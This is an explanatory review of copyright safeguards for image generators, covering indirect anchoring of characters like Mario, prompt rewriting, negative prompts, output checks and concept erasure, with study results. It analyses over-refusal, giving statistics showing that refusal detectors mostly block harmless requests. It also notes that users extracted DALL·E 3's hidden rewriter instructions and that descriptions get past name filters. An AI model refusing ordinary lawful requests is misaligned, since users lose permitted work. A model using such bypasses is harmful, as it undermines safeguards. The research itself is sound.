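| A | 0.2 (B), 0.3 (C), 0.8 (D) | 0.43 |
| B | 0.2 (A), 0.2 (C), 0.8 (D) | 0.40 |
| C | 0.3 (A), 0.2 (B), 0.8 (D) | 0.43 |
| D | 0.8 (A), 0.8 (B), 0.8 (C) | 0.80 |

The system shows the user B and never D. It doesn't refuse the request, and it needs no list of names or library of studio artwork. These are advantages for anyone worried about over-refusal.

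Chiba-Okabe and Su tested the selection step with SDXL, an open image generator. For each character, they used one detailed prompt that left out the character's name. The system made 40 pictures at a time and kept one, repeating this 250 times per character. Out of the 10,000 pictures for each prompt, it discarded the five that most resembled the copyrighted image. They think choosing ordinary pictures indirectly removes the distinctive parts, although the method never divides a picture into protected and unprotected parts.

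The system generates many pictures and discards nearly all of them, which takes considerable computation. It also gives a typical picture to a user who may have wanted an unusual one. Chiba-Okabe and Su warn that the most typical picture may reinforce stereotypes, for example if most of the samples show the same kind of person.

### When a famous character looks ordinary

Now suppose the prompt is "an Italian plumber" and the distances are the same as before. This time A, B and C all show Mario in slightly different poses, and D shows a gray-haired man repairing a sink in Naples. The system again shows B and discards D, the only picture that doesn't copy an existing character.

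Chiba-Okabe and Su found that SDXL associates the phrase "an Italian plumber" with Mario. When they scored real Mario artwork against that prompt, it rated as less original than the images SDXL typically made from it. They acknowledge that when most samples infringe, choosing the most typical one can make matters worse.

Castles are common in fantasy art because many artists independently follow the genre's conventions, while Mario is common because Nintendo and its fans keep redrawing one design. Only the first kind of repetition makes an element stock, but a model trained on the pictures treats both simply as frequent.

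Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that popularity alone does not end copyright protection. An element becomes free to use when it becomes generic or functional, as idioms do, but a distinctive character can stay protected however famous it is. Several of them had worked on the earlier frequency proposal, which treated elements that dominate a model's data as probably generic. They still think generative models could help measure genericity, but they don't explain how a model would distinguish a famous protected character like Mario from a generic element like a castle.

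The opposite mistake is also possible, because a distinctive work may not be under copyright. The *Mona Lisa* should score as highly original compared with ordinary portraits, but anyone may copy it. None of these scores reflects dates or licenses.

To deal with prompts like "an Italian plumber", Chiba-Okabe and Su built a larger system called PREGen. A language model first rewrites the user's prompt to remove names and other references to copyrighted characters, then writes 20 variations of the result. The image generator makes one picture from each, guided by a "negative prompt" that lists what to avoid. PREGen then keeps the picture with the lowest average distance from the rest. Using variations makes it less likely that a single phrase will make every picture resemble the same character.

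Rewriting a prompt may not be enough, because the rewrite can remove a character's name, which copyright doesn't protect, but keep the protected costume. For example, when given the prompt "Mario", GPT-4 described a plumber with a thick mustache, blue overalls and a red hat with a white "M".

Chiba-Okabe and Su tested three image generators on the names of 50 famous copyrighted characters. They used GPT-4o to check whether each character appeared in the picture. The table gives the average number of characters detected over three runs.

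| Image generator | No safeguard | Rewriting and negative prompt | PREGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | 39.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| PixArt-α | 28.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| SDXL | 41.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Without a safeguard, the generators produced 13 or 14 of the 50 characters from descriptions that did not name them, a case of indirect anchoring. PREGen reduced this to zero on two generators and to one on the third.

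Most of the improvement came from the existing method of rewriting with a negative prompt. PREGen reduced what remained by about half or somewhat more, but that was a difference of one to three characters out of 50. The experimenters also put the character's name in the negative prompt. They cite earlier evidence that a language model can usually identify the name, but their test did not include that step.

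Users also got less of what they asked for. When descriptions didn't name the character, Playground's score for matching the user's prompt fell from 0.82 without a safeguard to 0.73 with rewriting and 0.69 with PREGen. The pictures kept broad traits, such as being a cartoon mouse, but lost details. That loss is acceptable if it avoids an infringing picture, but it is over-refusal if the request was lawful. Because all 50 characters were under copyright, the test can't show how often PREGen would spoil a picture of a character someone had invented themselves.

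### With and without the original

To distinguish a famous element from a generic one, a researcher can ask whether an output would have been as easy to produce if the original had never existed. Scheffler, Tromer and Varia used this kind of comparison in 2022 to define substantial similarity. According to Hacohen and colleagues, the definition compares a work's Kolmogorov–Levin complexity with and without access to the older work. That complexity is roughly the length of the shortest program that can produce the work, plus a term for the program's running time.

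To produce the story of Barry, the boy with the comet-shaped scar, a program that can read Rowling's book needs only to change some names and reword the text, while a program without the book has to spell out each incident in full. The large difference in length between the two programs is evidence of borrowing. The book would help much less in producing the story about the school for radio magicians in Lagos. Mario's fame would not distort such a comparison, because the comparison measures how much one particular work contributes.

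In practice, nobody can find the shortest program that produces a novel. The measure makes the legal question more precise, but it cannot replace filtration, because shared ideas would also shorten the program and someone would still have to decide which elements are ideas.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) applied a similar comparison to model training. Cohen wanted a mathematical guarantee for users who fear copying a work by accident. An earlier definition, near access-freeness, limited how much more likely a model could be to produce a work than a "safe" model trained without it.

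Cohen proved that a model can satisfy that definition and still reproduce its training data word for word. A user can extract the data a little at a time with many prompts, or with a single prompt that contains only a book's ideas. In Cohen's example, a filter would find nothing copyrighted in a request for rhyming advice about getting through life, fear and loneliness, but the model responds with Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

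Cohen's replacement borrows from the clean room, a practice in engineering. A team receives a description of what a product must do but never sees the product itself, so any similarities come from independent work. The definition has three steps:

1. Choose a copyrighted work. Remove it from the training data, along with everything that stems from it, and train a model on what is left.
2. Call a user β-blameless if, whichever work is removed, the user's chance of copying it with this model is at most β. The same limit covers any other copyrighted work that the training data gives no access to.
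3. Call the training method (κ, β)-clean if every such user has at most a κ chance of copying any copyrighted work with the real model.

Hacohen and Elkin-Koren raise a case against simpler tests. Suppose a model trains on Andy Warhol's prints of the musician Prince, but not on the Lynn Goldsmith photograph he based them on. If the model then produces something very like the photograph, it may still have copied it, even though the photograph wasn't in the training data. Cohen's clean room deals with this case by removing everything that stems from the work, so it would exclude the prints as well as the photograph.

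The definition relies on two functions that Cohen doesn't specify. Given a work, one returns its ideas and the other returns every substantially similar work. Cohen says precise definitions may be impossible and treats this as an advantage, since the theorems hold however a reader interprets the functions. Leaving them unspecified is reasonable for a proof, but a filter would have to compute them. A developer would also need to know which works stem from which.

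Cohen's main positive result concerns differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single item can affect the model. It gives clean-room protection if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item stems from any copyrighted work. Such a dataset could contain the *Abbey Road* album cover or a parody of it, but not both. The user's risk of copying is then at most about:

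$$e^{\varepsilon} \times \beta \times N$$

*N* is the number of copyrighted works the data gives access to, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 5 and *N* is 200,000, the formula multiplies β by about 30 million. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could reach a β between one in a million and one in a billion. The formula limits the risk to about 3 percent if β is one in a billion, but it provides no guarantee if β is one in a million, because the limit is then above 100 percent. Cohen describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest.

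A golden dataset would also solve the counting problem. Mario would appear in it once at most, while castles would appear many times because many people had drawn their own. But to build one, a developer would have to trace every fan drawing, screenshot and parody back to its source. Cohen agrees with critics that this is unrealistic for the huge datasets behind general-purpose models, though it may be practical in narrower settings.

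### Why memorization is a poor substitute

Developers can more easily test what a model has memorized, by trying to make it reproduce its training data and recording what comes out. Haviv and colleagues argue that this is a poor proxy for infringement, because it counts material that copyright doesn't protect and misses some that it does.

Researchers have extracted phone numbers, book titles and a generic mannequin that online sellers use to display T-shirts from AI models. Copyright does not cover the first two, and probably not the mannequin either. The prompt in an extraction test may also supply much of the answer. In one study, researchers recovered passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting models with text from the novel. The 1925 novel has been in the US public domain since 2021, so a filter that blocked memorized text would block passages that anyone in the US may print.

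Conversely, a model can draw Mario in a pose that appears in no training picture, or retell a novel's plot in new words. Either output could infringe, but a search for matching training data would find nothing. A blocklist based on extraction tests would therefore stop the mannequin and could miss the story about Barry.

A serious opposing view, from Cooper and Grimmelmann, is that a model that has memorized a work is itself a copy of it in the legal sense. A Munich court took a similar position in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, treating song lyrics memorized in a model's weights as reproductions. Haviv and colleagues reply that the presence of information is not enough to make a model a copy. An encrypted file is arguably not a copy if nobody has the key, and scientists who reconstruct a picture from a brain scan have not shown that the brain contains a copy of it. They also point out that people who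 run extraction tests add their own knowledge and effort, whereas ordinary software can open a PDF without either.

The outcome matters a great deal to companies that train and distribute models, but less to the design of an output filter, because blocking an output leaves the weights unchanged. Haviv and colleagues recommend asking whether an output is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity is literal, whether it persists across prompts, and whether it would arise without access to the original. Their analysis mainly concerns US law.

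### A language model as judge

In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) tried to automate judging how similar two works of fiction are. Their system, PSALM, compares two texts under a reading of European Union copyright law. Six evaluators measure similarity in writing style, narrative voice, character, plot structure, scene sequence and world-building. Four others check whether the similarity might be lawful as parody, pastiche, quotation or scènes à faire (stock elements). Despite the European framework, the evaluator for scènes à faire draws largely on American cases, including *Nichols*.

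Each evaluator prompts a language model, GPT-5-nano, with five or six narrower questions about the texts. The model answers each one on a five-level scale, then weights the answers by set percentages and gives a verdict worth 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. For characters, distinctive traits, development and relationships count most. A role such as "mentor" counts very little, because stock figures have roles too. Scharrenberg and Sun based the weights on their reading of legal and literary theory and did not fit them to decided cases.

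The evaluators were tested on 50 pairs of texts, five for each evaluator, written to represent the five levels. GPT-5-nano judged every pair five times. About 95 percent of its scores were within 0.1 of the intended score, and the average error was 0.037. It performed worst on character and pastiche.

These results are good, but they show only that the model applies PSALM's criteria consistently. Scharrenberg and Sun wrote the criteria, test pairs and expected answers themselves, and no copyright lawyer, judge or literary scholar checked whether the scores match expert opinion. They acknowledge this and call expert validation the most pressing next step.

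They then used PSALM on Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on about 500 question-and-passage pairs, using modern Dutch and English translations of eleven Dutch authors from before 1900. On the English passages they later tried to make it forget, the average score rose from 0.18 to 1.00 for style and voice, and from 0.21 to 0.99 for character, plot, scenes and world-building.

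Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that the training caused imitation well beyond verbatim copying. But the average score for overlapping words also rose from 0.05 to 1.00, so the model was mostly reciting the passages. A recited passage also matches the original in style and plot.

The next stage, a better test, used an unlearning method, which is further training meant to make a model forget chosen passages. Exact matches on those passages fell to zero, and two looser measures of shared wording fell to between 0.15 and 0.20. Style and voice scored between 0.25 and 0.35, still somewhat above the original English average. Some individual outputs remained very similar to their sources, especially in characters and world-building.

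This suggests that some imitation can remain after the wording is gone, but the effect is fairly small. Scharrenberg and Sun also report, based on statistical tests, that the unlearned models had not returned to their original state. But the table they cite compares the unlearned models with the fully trained ones, on passages the models were supposed to keep, so it doesn't establish this.

A filter could not use these scores directly. All the source works were in the public domain, so a filter that blocked high-scoring text would have blocked only lawful text. PSALM also reports stock material separately, whereas a court following *Altai* would remove it before measuring similarity. The scènes à faire score stayed between about 0.5 and 0.67 whether the model was reciting a passage or had never trained on it. Someone would still have to decide whether the stock material accounted for the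 similarity.

Adding up weighted answers also differs from legal reasoning, in which one missing requirement can defeat a claim or defense. Under EU law, a parody must differ noticeably from the original, but PSALM could still give points for humor to a text that doesn't. The system has no evaluators for some lawful uses, such as teaching, so it may overstate the risk. It also requires the comparison work to be identified in advance, and Scharrenberg and Sun tested it only on short passages.

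PSALM is reportedly more reliable at recognizing very high or very low similarity than at deciding borderline cases. A developer could therefore use it to choose outputs for a person to review, after checking that somebody owns the copyright in the older work. Without validation by legal experts, a high score would not justify telling a user that a story infringes copyright.

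## Handling ordinary image and video requests that produce famous characters

Copyright doesn't protect the words "videogame" and "plumber", or the idea of putting a plumber in a video game. But when researchers typed only those words into image generators in 2024, the pictures consistently showed Mario. The prompt didn't name a character or describe a costume, so the red cap, mustache and overalls came from the model.

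*Indirect anchoring* occurs when a model produces a protected character from generic words that don't name it. This is the hardest case for a filter because the prompt contains only elements that copyright doesn't protect, yet the output contains a protected character. Someone who reads the prompt will correctly find nothing wrong with it.

### How few words it takes

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang et al., 2024) measured how often this happens and which remedies help. The study, known as CopyCat, used 50 popular characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and Monkey D. Luffy. It tested five image generators and one video generator, all from 2023 or early 2024. Most of the detailed results come from Playground v2.5, which made the best pictures of the open models.

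They gave each picture two scores. For the first, they asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, whether it detected any copyrighted character and, if so, which one. Six of the researchers labeled 200 pictures by hand, and GPT-4V's answers matched the majority's on 82.5 percent of them. Agreement fell to 69 percent when the question named the character to look for.

The second score measured fidelity to the request. If the character was Mickey Mouse, for instance, another model estimated the probability that the picture showed "a cartoon mouse". Pictures made from correctly spelled names averaged about 0.74, and those made from names with three wrong letters averaged 0.33, so these are rough benchmarks for good and bad fidelity.

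The first score measures recognition, which isn't the same as infringement. The 50 characters include Snow White, Cinderella, Rapunzel, Puss in Boots and Thor, who come from folk tales and myths. Disney owns its designs for Snow White, but anyone may draw the Grimms' heroine. A detector trained mostly on the Disney version could flag both, and the study didn't test for that mistake.

Playground produced about 30 of the 50 characters when given their names. When given descriptions of about 60 words without the names, it produced nearly half of them. Five well-chosen keywords worked almost as well as a description, and twenty worked better.

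To find the keywords, He and colleagues had GPT-4 list 50 words for each character and then ranked the words in several ways. The best ranking counted how often each word appeared alongside the character's name in LAION, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web. This suggests that the problem comes from the training data. If captions that mention video games and plumbers usually accompany pictures of Mario, the model learns to produce Mario when asked for a video game plumber.

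Misspelled names, by contrast, rarely produced the characters. With one wrong letter in each name, Playground produced only 8 of the 50 characters, and with three wrong letters it produced one. Extending a blocklist to catch misspellings such as "Maroi" would therefore add little protection, at least on that model. DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator at the time, refused prompts that named the characters but drew some of them from descriptions.

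### The problem in 2026

Image generators have improved a great deal since CopyCat, but they still produce famous characters that users did not name. In October 2026 the startup VN.ai published a comparison of 15 generators. According to *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, on the Russian film site Фильм Про, all 15, including Google's Nano Banana and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, produced a protected character at least once when the user had not named it.

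VN.ai sells checks for copyright infringement in generative AI, so it benefits if developers and studios think the problem is widespread. "At least once" is also a weak statistic, because any generator will probably fail once if testers try enough prompts. It shows that none of the 15 generators had eliminated the problem, but not how often an ordinary user will run into it.

VN.ai also assessed "brand safety", meaning whether a generator put famous characters into scenes of violence or drug use, for example. Midjourney v8.1 did so for 37 percent of text prompts. MiniMax H3 broke the brand safety standards in 55 percent of cases when it made videos from a starting image. Both numbers matter to studios, but neither measures how often indirect anchoring occurs.

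Seedance did noticeably better after Hollywood studios sent formal demands, Фильм Про reported. The Motion Picture Association had sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter in February 2026, and on August 17 the two signed an agreement to strengthen the safeguards on Seedance and ByteDance's image model, Seedream, according to ETtoday's *生成電影角色引發版權疑慮 字節跳動與好萊塢現達成AI著作權協議* (2026). A developer under pressure can evidently reduce the number of protected characters its model produces. VN.ai's reported measures don't show whether Seedance also began to refuse more harmless requests.

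### Why refusing the request is the wrong remedy

The easiest response is to predict which prompts will produce a character and refuse them. Luxi He and colleagues built two detectors that could make this prediction, though for a different purpose. One used a language model to check whether the prompt resembled a copyrighted character. The other compared the prompt with a database of character descriptions. They tested both on 200 descriptions of characters and 200 ordinary prompts.

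The language model did slightly better. It caught 93.7 percent of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3 percent of the ordinary prompts. But people rarely ask for characters. If one request in 100 describes a character, then out of 10,000 requests the detector would catch about 94 of the 100 descriptions and flag about 330 harmless requests, so more than three-quarters of the refusals would be mistakes.

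The test was also fairly easy, because one group of prompts deliberately described characters and the other was chosen as unlikely to cause trouble. Neither group covers prompts like "videogame, plumber."

Even a perfect prediction that a request for a video game plumber would produce Nintendo's character would not justify refusing it. In *Nichols*, Learned Hand would not let a playwright own a quarrel between two fathers, and a plumber in a video game is a much more general idea. Refusing the prompt because Nintendo's character is so famous would effectively give Nintendo control over plumbers in video games. Under that approach, the more famous a character became, the more ordinary words users would be unable to use in prompts.

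The refusal wouldn't help the user either, because someone who typed "plumber", unlike someone who typed "Mario", has no name to take out. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* reports that Midjourney, which several studios have sued, has argued that it cannot actively police tens of millions of users and relies on notices from copyright owners. Whether or not that argument holds for people who set out to get Darth Vader, policing users is irrelevant when the user only asked for a plumber.

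Returning the picture of Mario isn't acceptable either. Luxi He and colleagues warn that people who get a protected character by accident may still face legal liability, and a user who has never played a Nintendo game may not recognize the problem. The user should get a plumber who isn't Mario. The remaining remedies are ways to produce one, and they differ mainly in how much else they change.

### Rewriting the prompt

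A language model rewrote every prompt before DALL·E 3 drew it. Users extracted what appear to be the language model's instructions, which were to replace a copyrighted character with "a specific different character" who had, for example, another color or hair style.

The same instructions allowed the names of artists whose latest work was made before 1912, such as Van Gogh. For later artists, such as Picasso, the language model had to replace the name with three adjectives, an artistic movement or era, and the main medium. This is a concept-level rule about style, but it's less restrictive than a refusal because the user still gets a picture with many of the qualities they asked for.

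He and colleagues adapted these instructions for GPT-4 and tested them on the 50 names. The number of characters Playground produced fell from about 30 to 14. Fidelity rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.80, probably because the longer prompts gave the generator more detail.

GPT-4 sometimes removed the name but kept the costume, as Chiba-Okabe and Su also found. Failed rewrites contained, on average, 0.67 of the character's five strongest keywords, compared with 0.39 for successful ones.

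Users lose more when they had something specific in mind. A person who typed two words has made few choices and loses little, but someone who wrote a paragraph describing their own plumber, with a red cap because their grandfather wore one, may get a famous character instead of the plumber they described.

### Steering away from a character

A negative prompt, like the one in PREGen, takes effect while the generator is making the picture. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step. To use a negative prompt, it makes two predictions of the noise, one for the user's prompt and one for the negative prompt, and combines them:

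$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{neg}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{neg}})$$

Here *w* is the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the prompts affect the picture. He et al. used 3 for Playground, which makes the combined prediction three times the prediction for the prompt minus twice the prediction for the negative prompt. Each step therefore moves the picture toward "plumber" and away from "Mario".

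The table shows how many of 50 characters Playground produced, averaged over three runs. The prompt was the character's name in the first column of results and GPT-4's rewrite in the second. The ten keywords in the last row were the five that appeared most often with the name in LAION and the five that the model's text encoder represented most similarly to the name.

| Negative prompt | Name as prompt | Rewritten prompt |
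|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and ten keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Telling the generator to avoid a "copyrighted character" had no effect. Copyright status isn't visible in a picture, so the model had little chance to learn which images the phrase describes. The instruction has to specify which character to avoid.

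Rewriting and steering worked much better together than separately. The combination left 1.7 characters on Stable Diffusion XL, 2.0 on DeepFloyd IF and 4.7 on PixArt-α. It worked less well for video, where VideoFusion still produced 11.3 characters, down from 28.3.

Those results are for prompts that began as names. The test more relevant to indirect anchoring started from ordinary words. With five LAION keywords as the prompt, Playground produced 19.7 characters, and adding the character's name to the negative prompt reduced this to 12.3. With 60-word descriptions, the number fell from 21.0 to 10.3. Fidelity hardly changed in either case. Negative prompting alone therefore removed roughly a third to a half of the accidental characters.

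He and colleagues supplied the correct name in all these tests. A working system would have to infer it, so they built the two prompt detectors. A detector with a 3 percent false positive rate does much less harm when it is used to steer the generator than when it is used to refuse requests. If it wrongly flags a prompt as likely to produce Mario, the generator steers away from Mario in a picture that would not have contained him anyway, and the user may not notice any difference.

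Keywords are riskier than names in a negative prompt. "Red hat" may help to suppress Mario, but copyright doesn't protect the idea of a red hat, and a user may have asked for one. The fidelity score wouldn't reflect the missing hat, since it measures only whether the picture shows the broad subject. A careful system would put the name in the negative prompt first, and add keywords only if the character still appears and the user hasn't asked for those features.

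### Checking the picture and trying again

An output check can catch Mario however he got there. It also avoids penalizing anyone whose prompt looked suspicious but produced an original character.

Checking each output for famous characters takes time. In CopyCat, Playground took 5.1 seconds to make a picture and GPT-4V took another 3.8 seconds to check it. Today's models are faster and cheaper, but a second model still has to check each picture. Video requires more checking. CopyCat checked the first, middle and last frames of each 16-frame clip. A developer who samples a longer video that sparsely will miss a character who appears only between the sampled frames.

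The system also needs a sensible response when the check finds a character. Generating another picture may not help, because indirect anchoring is so consistent. If a prompt produces Mario 95 percent of the time, there is a 77 percent chance that five attempts in a row will all produce him.

A better approach would put the detected character's name in the negative prompt and redraw the image. GPT-4V already identified characters by name when it checked images. A system could draw "videogame, plumber" normally, detect Mario, and then draw it again with "Mario" as the negative prompt. The user would wait a few seconds longer and never see a warning. The system would redraw an image only if the first version contained a famous character. CopyCat tested the parts of this loop separately but not together.

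A detector that disagrees with people on 17.5 percent of pictures will still let some famous characters through and replace some original ones. It can also confuse a studio's version of a character with a public-domain one. As He and colleagues point out, the Mickey Mouse of *Steamboat Willie* had no white gloves, while the modern Mickey has them. The label "Mickey Mouse" alone doesn't distinguish the two versions, so a developer should also compare the picture against the features that are still under copyright.

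### Choosing a substitute

Steering specifies only what the generator should avoid. A developer can also name another figure for it to draw in place of, say, Mario, and the choice of figure matters a great deal.

*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models and Where to Find Them* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) examines this choice for permanent changes to a model. Many erasure methods retrain the generator to treat the unwanted words like a fixed, neutral prompt, such as "a photo" or no words at all. Bui's team tried seven kinds of replacement on ordinary subjects from five categories, such as dogs, vehicles and musical instruments. They generated 500 pictures of each subject and used an image classifier to count how many were still recognizable.

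Replacing the target with a synonym did the least damage to other subjects but was also the least effective at removing the target. A model that learns to treat "garbage truck" as "waste collection vehicle" still draws garbage trucks. Unrelated replacements were no better than an empty prompt. The best replacements were closely related to the target but clearly distinct from it, such as a moving van for a garbage truck or a Clumber spaniel for an English springer.

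For characters, this suggests replacing Mario with another cheerful workman in a cartoon style, rather than leaving a blank or listing Mario's clothes. Describing his costume works like using a synonym for his name, which is the mistake GPT-4 made in its rewrites.

Bui and colleagues also developed Adaptive Guided Erasure, a method that finds the replacement automatically. As it retrains the model, it repeatedly looks for the concept, or mixture of concepts, that the change disturbs most and that still differs from the target. It uses that concept as the replacement and trains the model to keep drawing it properly. In their tests, this preserved harmless concepts almost perfectly.

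When software replaces a copyrighted character with a similar one, the substitute may also be copyrighted. The closest substitute for Mario is probably his brother Luigi, whom Nintendo also owns. A developer who lets the software choose any substitute might swap one infringement for another, so the list of candidates should contain only characters that anyone may use.

A substitution during generation would be easier to limit than one built into the model, because the system could apply it only after a check had found Mario. Bui's experiments changed the model's weights, so they are indirect evidence for substitution during generation. The reasoning about close relatives should still apply, but it would need testing.

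### What erasure takes with it

Concept erasure is attractive because a model that can't draw Mario won't produce him, whatever the prompt says. In practice, the concept often survives in some form, and the model gets worse at drawing related concepts.

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion. They combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colors and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car". They generated four pictures per prompt with each edited model, or 20,224 per model, and used recognition models to check what the pictures contained.

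Before any erasure, the recognition model CLIP detected the requested object in about 92 percent of pictures. Afterward, it detected objects that the edited models were supposed to keep in between 53 and 67 percent of pictures, depending on the erasure method. The losses were greatest for objects most like the erased one. After the researchers erased "blue couch", for example, none of the edited models could still draw a blue chair.

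Across all the prompts that should have failed, the edited models also still produced the erased object 23 to 34 percent of the time. Erasing "bird" blocked the prompt "a bird" but not "a red bird". Broad categories were even harder to remove. After "vehicle" was erased, prompts for particular kinds of vehicle, such as cars, still produced a vehicle more than 91 percent of the time with every method.

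Saha and colleagues found a stranger side effect when a prompt contained two objects. After they erased "bench" from a model, a request for a wooden bench and a bird could produce a wooden bird. The original model misplaced attributes like this in about 35 percent of pictures, and the edited models did so in 52 to 61 percent. A user would think the model had become worse at following instructions and would have no reason to connect the problem with copyright.

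These were household objects and animals, so the exact figures may not apply to cartoon characters, but both weaknesses are relevant to them. Indirect anchoring reaches a concept without using its usual name, so a developer who erases "Mario" can't assume that "videogame, plumber" will stop producing the character.

The evidence on how far the damage spreads is mixed. Bui and colleagues found that erasing English springers badly affected other dog breeds but left most unrelated subjects almost unchanged. The exceptions were "oboe" and "bell cote", a small structure that holds church bells. The original model had drawn these recognizably only about 60 percent of the time, and its drawings of them got worse whatever was erased. Saha's average losses are hard to reconcile with so little harm to unrelated subjects, although the two groups used different methods and prompts. Both found the most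 damage in subjects closely related to the erased one.

### Separating Snoopy from cartoons in general

Removing one character from an image generator also degrades similar characters, because the model doesn't store each one separately. The generator turns each word of the prompt into a list of numbers, called a value vector, that influences the picture. The vector for Snoopy reflects features unique to Snoopy, but also clean outlines, flat colors and other features he shares with Mickey Mouse and Pikachu. Removing everything in the Snoopy vector therefore removes some of what makes the others look like cartoons.

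Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, tried to remove only the part that belongs to the target. Their method, CARE, builds on an earlier one called AdaVD. If *t* is the vector for the target and *v* is a vector from the user's prompt, AdaVD subtracts the part of *v* that points in the same direction as *t*:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v - \delta\,\frac{\langle t, v\rangle}{\langle t, t\rangle}\,t$$

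The angle brackets denote the dot product, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The factor δ stays close to zero unless the prompt resembles the target.

CARE uses the same subtraction with a different direction, *d*. The developer first records the vectors for a few concepts that should survive, by default six, and stacks them in a matrix *B*. With *M* concepts, the new direction is:

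$$d = \left(\tfrac{1}{M}B^{\top}B + \gamma I\right)^{-1} t$$

The matrix in parentheses is large in the directions that the surviving concepts use, so its inverse shrinks those directions in *t*. The number γ controls how much they shrink. A very large γ recovers AdaVD's direction, and a small one protects the surviving concepts more.

In an invented example, each concept has only two features, "looks like a cartoon" and "looks like Snoopy in particular", so Snoopy is (1, 1) and Mickey is (1, 0). If the surviving concepts are also all (1, 0), γ is 0.5, and the gate is fully open, CARE's direction is about (0.67, 2), which points mostly along the Snoopy feature.

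| | Before | After AdaVD's subtraction | After CARE's subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.6, −0.2) |
| Mickey | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.9, −0.3) |

AdaVD's subtraction removes Snoopy completely, along with half of Mickey's cartoon look. CARE's subtraction removes what is particular to Snoopy, leaves something somewhat cartoonish in its place, and changes Mickey less than half as much as AdaVD's does. In the real method, the gate would further reduce the effect on Mickey.

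Upman and colleagues tested CARE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model. They measured erasure with a CLIP score, which rates how well pictures still match the erased name, and damage with FID, a distance between the pictures a model made before and after the change. Lower is better for both. MACE, which retrains part of the model, was one of the six methods in Saha's tests. These are Upman's results for erasing Snoopy.

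| Method | Snoopy (CLIP) | Mickey (FID) | SpongeBob (FID) | Pikachu (FID) | Dog (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 28.51 | – | – | – | – |
| MACE | 20.78 | 118.01 | 111.90 | 81.99 | 43.27 |
| Negative prompt | 23.66 | 59.58 | 78.74 | 52.37 | 67.51 |
| AdaVD | 20.28 | 5.72 | 8.56 | 5.79 | 2.32 |
| CARE | 19.42 | 4.43 | 7.42 | 4.74 | 1.95 |

CARE beat AdaVD in every column, but AdaVD had already achieved most of the improvement over retraining. Upman's group copied the figures for the other methods from the AdaVD paper and did not rerun the tests.

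The negative prompt looks far worse here than in CopyCat. CopyCat tested whether users still got the broad subject they requested, while FID registers any change in the pictures, including changes nobody would mind. The CARE comparison also measured the effect on prompts unrelated to Snoopy. That effect is a good reason to steer only after a request has been flagged, since a permanent list of characters to avoid would alter everyone's pictures.

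CARE also did well on people, who are difficult because faces have so much in common. When it erased Bruce Lee, its FID for Tom Cruise was 5.89, compared with 13.11 for AdaVD, and it erased Lee more strongly. When erasing Van Gogh, CARE disturbed Picasso, Monet and Caravaggio less than AdaVD did, but it disturbed Andy Warhol very slightly more.

The method was less effective at erasing several characters at once. With Snoopy and Mickey both erased, Mickey's CLIP score was 22.55, compared with 19.93 for AdaVD and 26.57 with no erasure, so a good deal of Mickey's likeness remained. Erasing SpongeBob as well barely changed Mickey's score. The largest test of character erasure here involved three characters, while Disney's agreement with OpenAI covered more than 200.

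CARE's results also depend on its settings. For Bruce Lee, a γ of 0.10 erased practically nothing, while 0.20 worked very well. Erasure was much weaker when the surviving concepts were closely related to him, because the method then protected some of his own features. This is a problem for copyright, where a developer may most want to keep the concepts closest to the erased one. To erase the modern Mickey and keep the 1928 one, CARE would have to separate two versions that share nearly everything, and these results give no evidence that it could.

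One practical advantage of CARE over retraining is that a developer could switch it off for a studio that has licensed its own character. CARE acts while the picture is being made and leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas retraining removes the character for everyone. CARE adds 0.7 percent to the generation time.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

For a prompt like "videogame, plumber", the most promising approach is to generate the picture, check it for a famous character, and steer away only if one appears. Prompt rewriting is a reasonable addition when the user has typed very little. Erasure makes more sense for a few characters that a developer has decided never to produce in any version. The table lists the trade-offs, with CopyCat's figures where they apply.

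| Intervention | What it blocks | What it misses | What it damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing listed names | Prompts that name a character | Generic words and descriptions | Free versions of the character, and anything else with the same name |
| Refusing prompts that seem likely to produce a character | Over 90 percent of detailed descriptions | The remaining descriptions, and possibly many two-word prompts | 3 to 4 percent of ordinary requests, plus generic ideas linked to a famous character |
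| Rewriting the prompt | About half of the characters that Playground drew from names | Characters whose costume stays in the rewrite | Details the user chose |
| Negative prompt | About a third to a half of accidental characters, and more after rewriting | Characters the system can't identify, and many in video | Free features such as a red hat, if the list includes them |
| Checking the output and regenerating | Recognizable characters, whatever the prompt | Detector errors, obscure characters and brief appearances in video | Speed and computing cost, and free versions that resemble a studio's |
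| Substituting a related figure | The target, if the substitute is clearly different | The target, if the substitute is only a synonym | Mostly close relatives, and least when the substitute is itself a close relative |
| Erasure by changing the weights | Most direct requests for the concept | Variants, subtypes and other indirect routes | Related concepts, placement of colors and materials, and every lawful use of the character |
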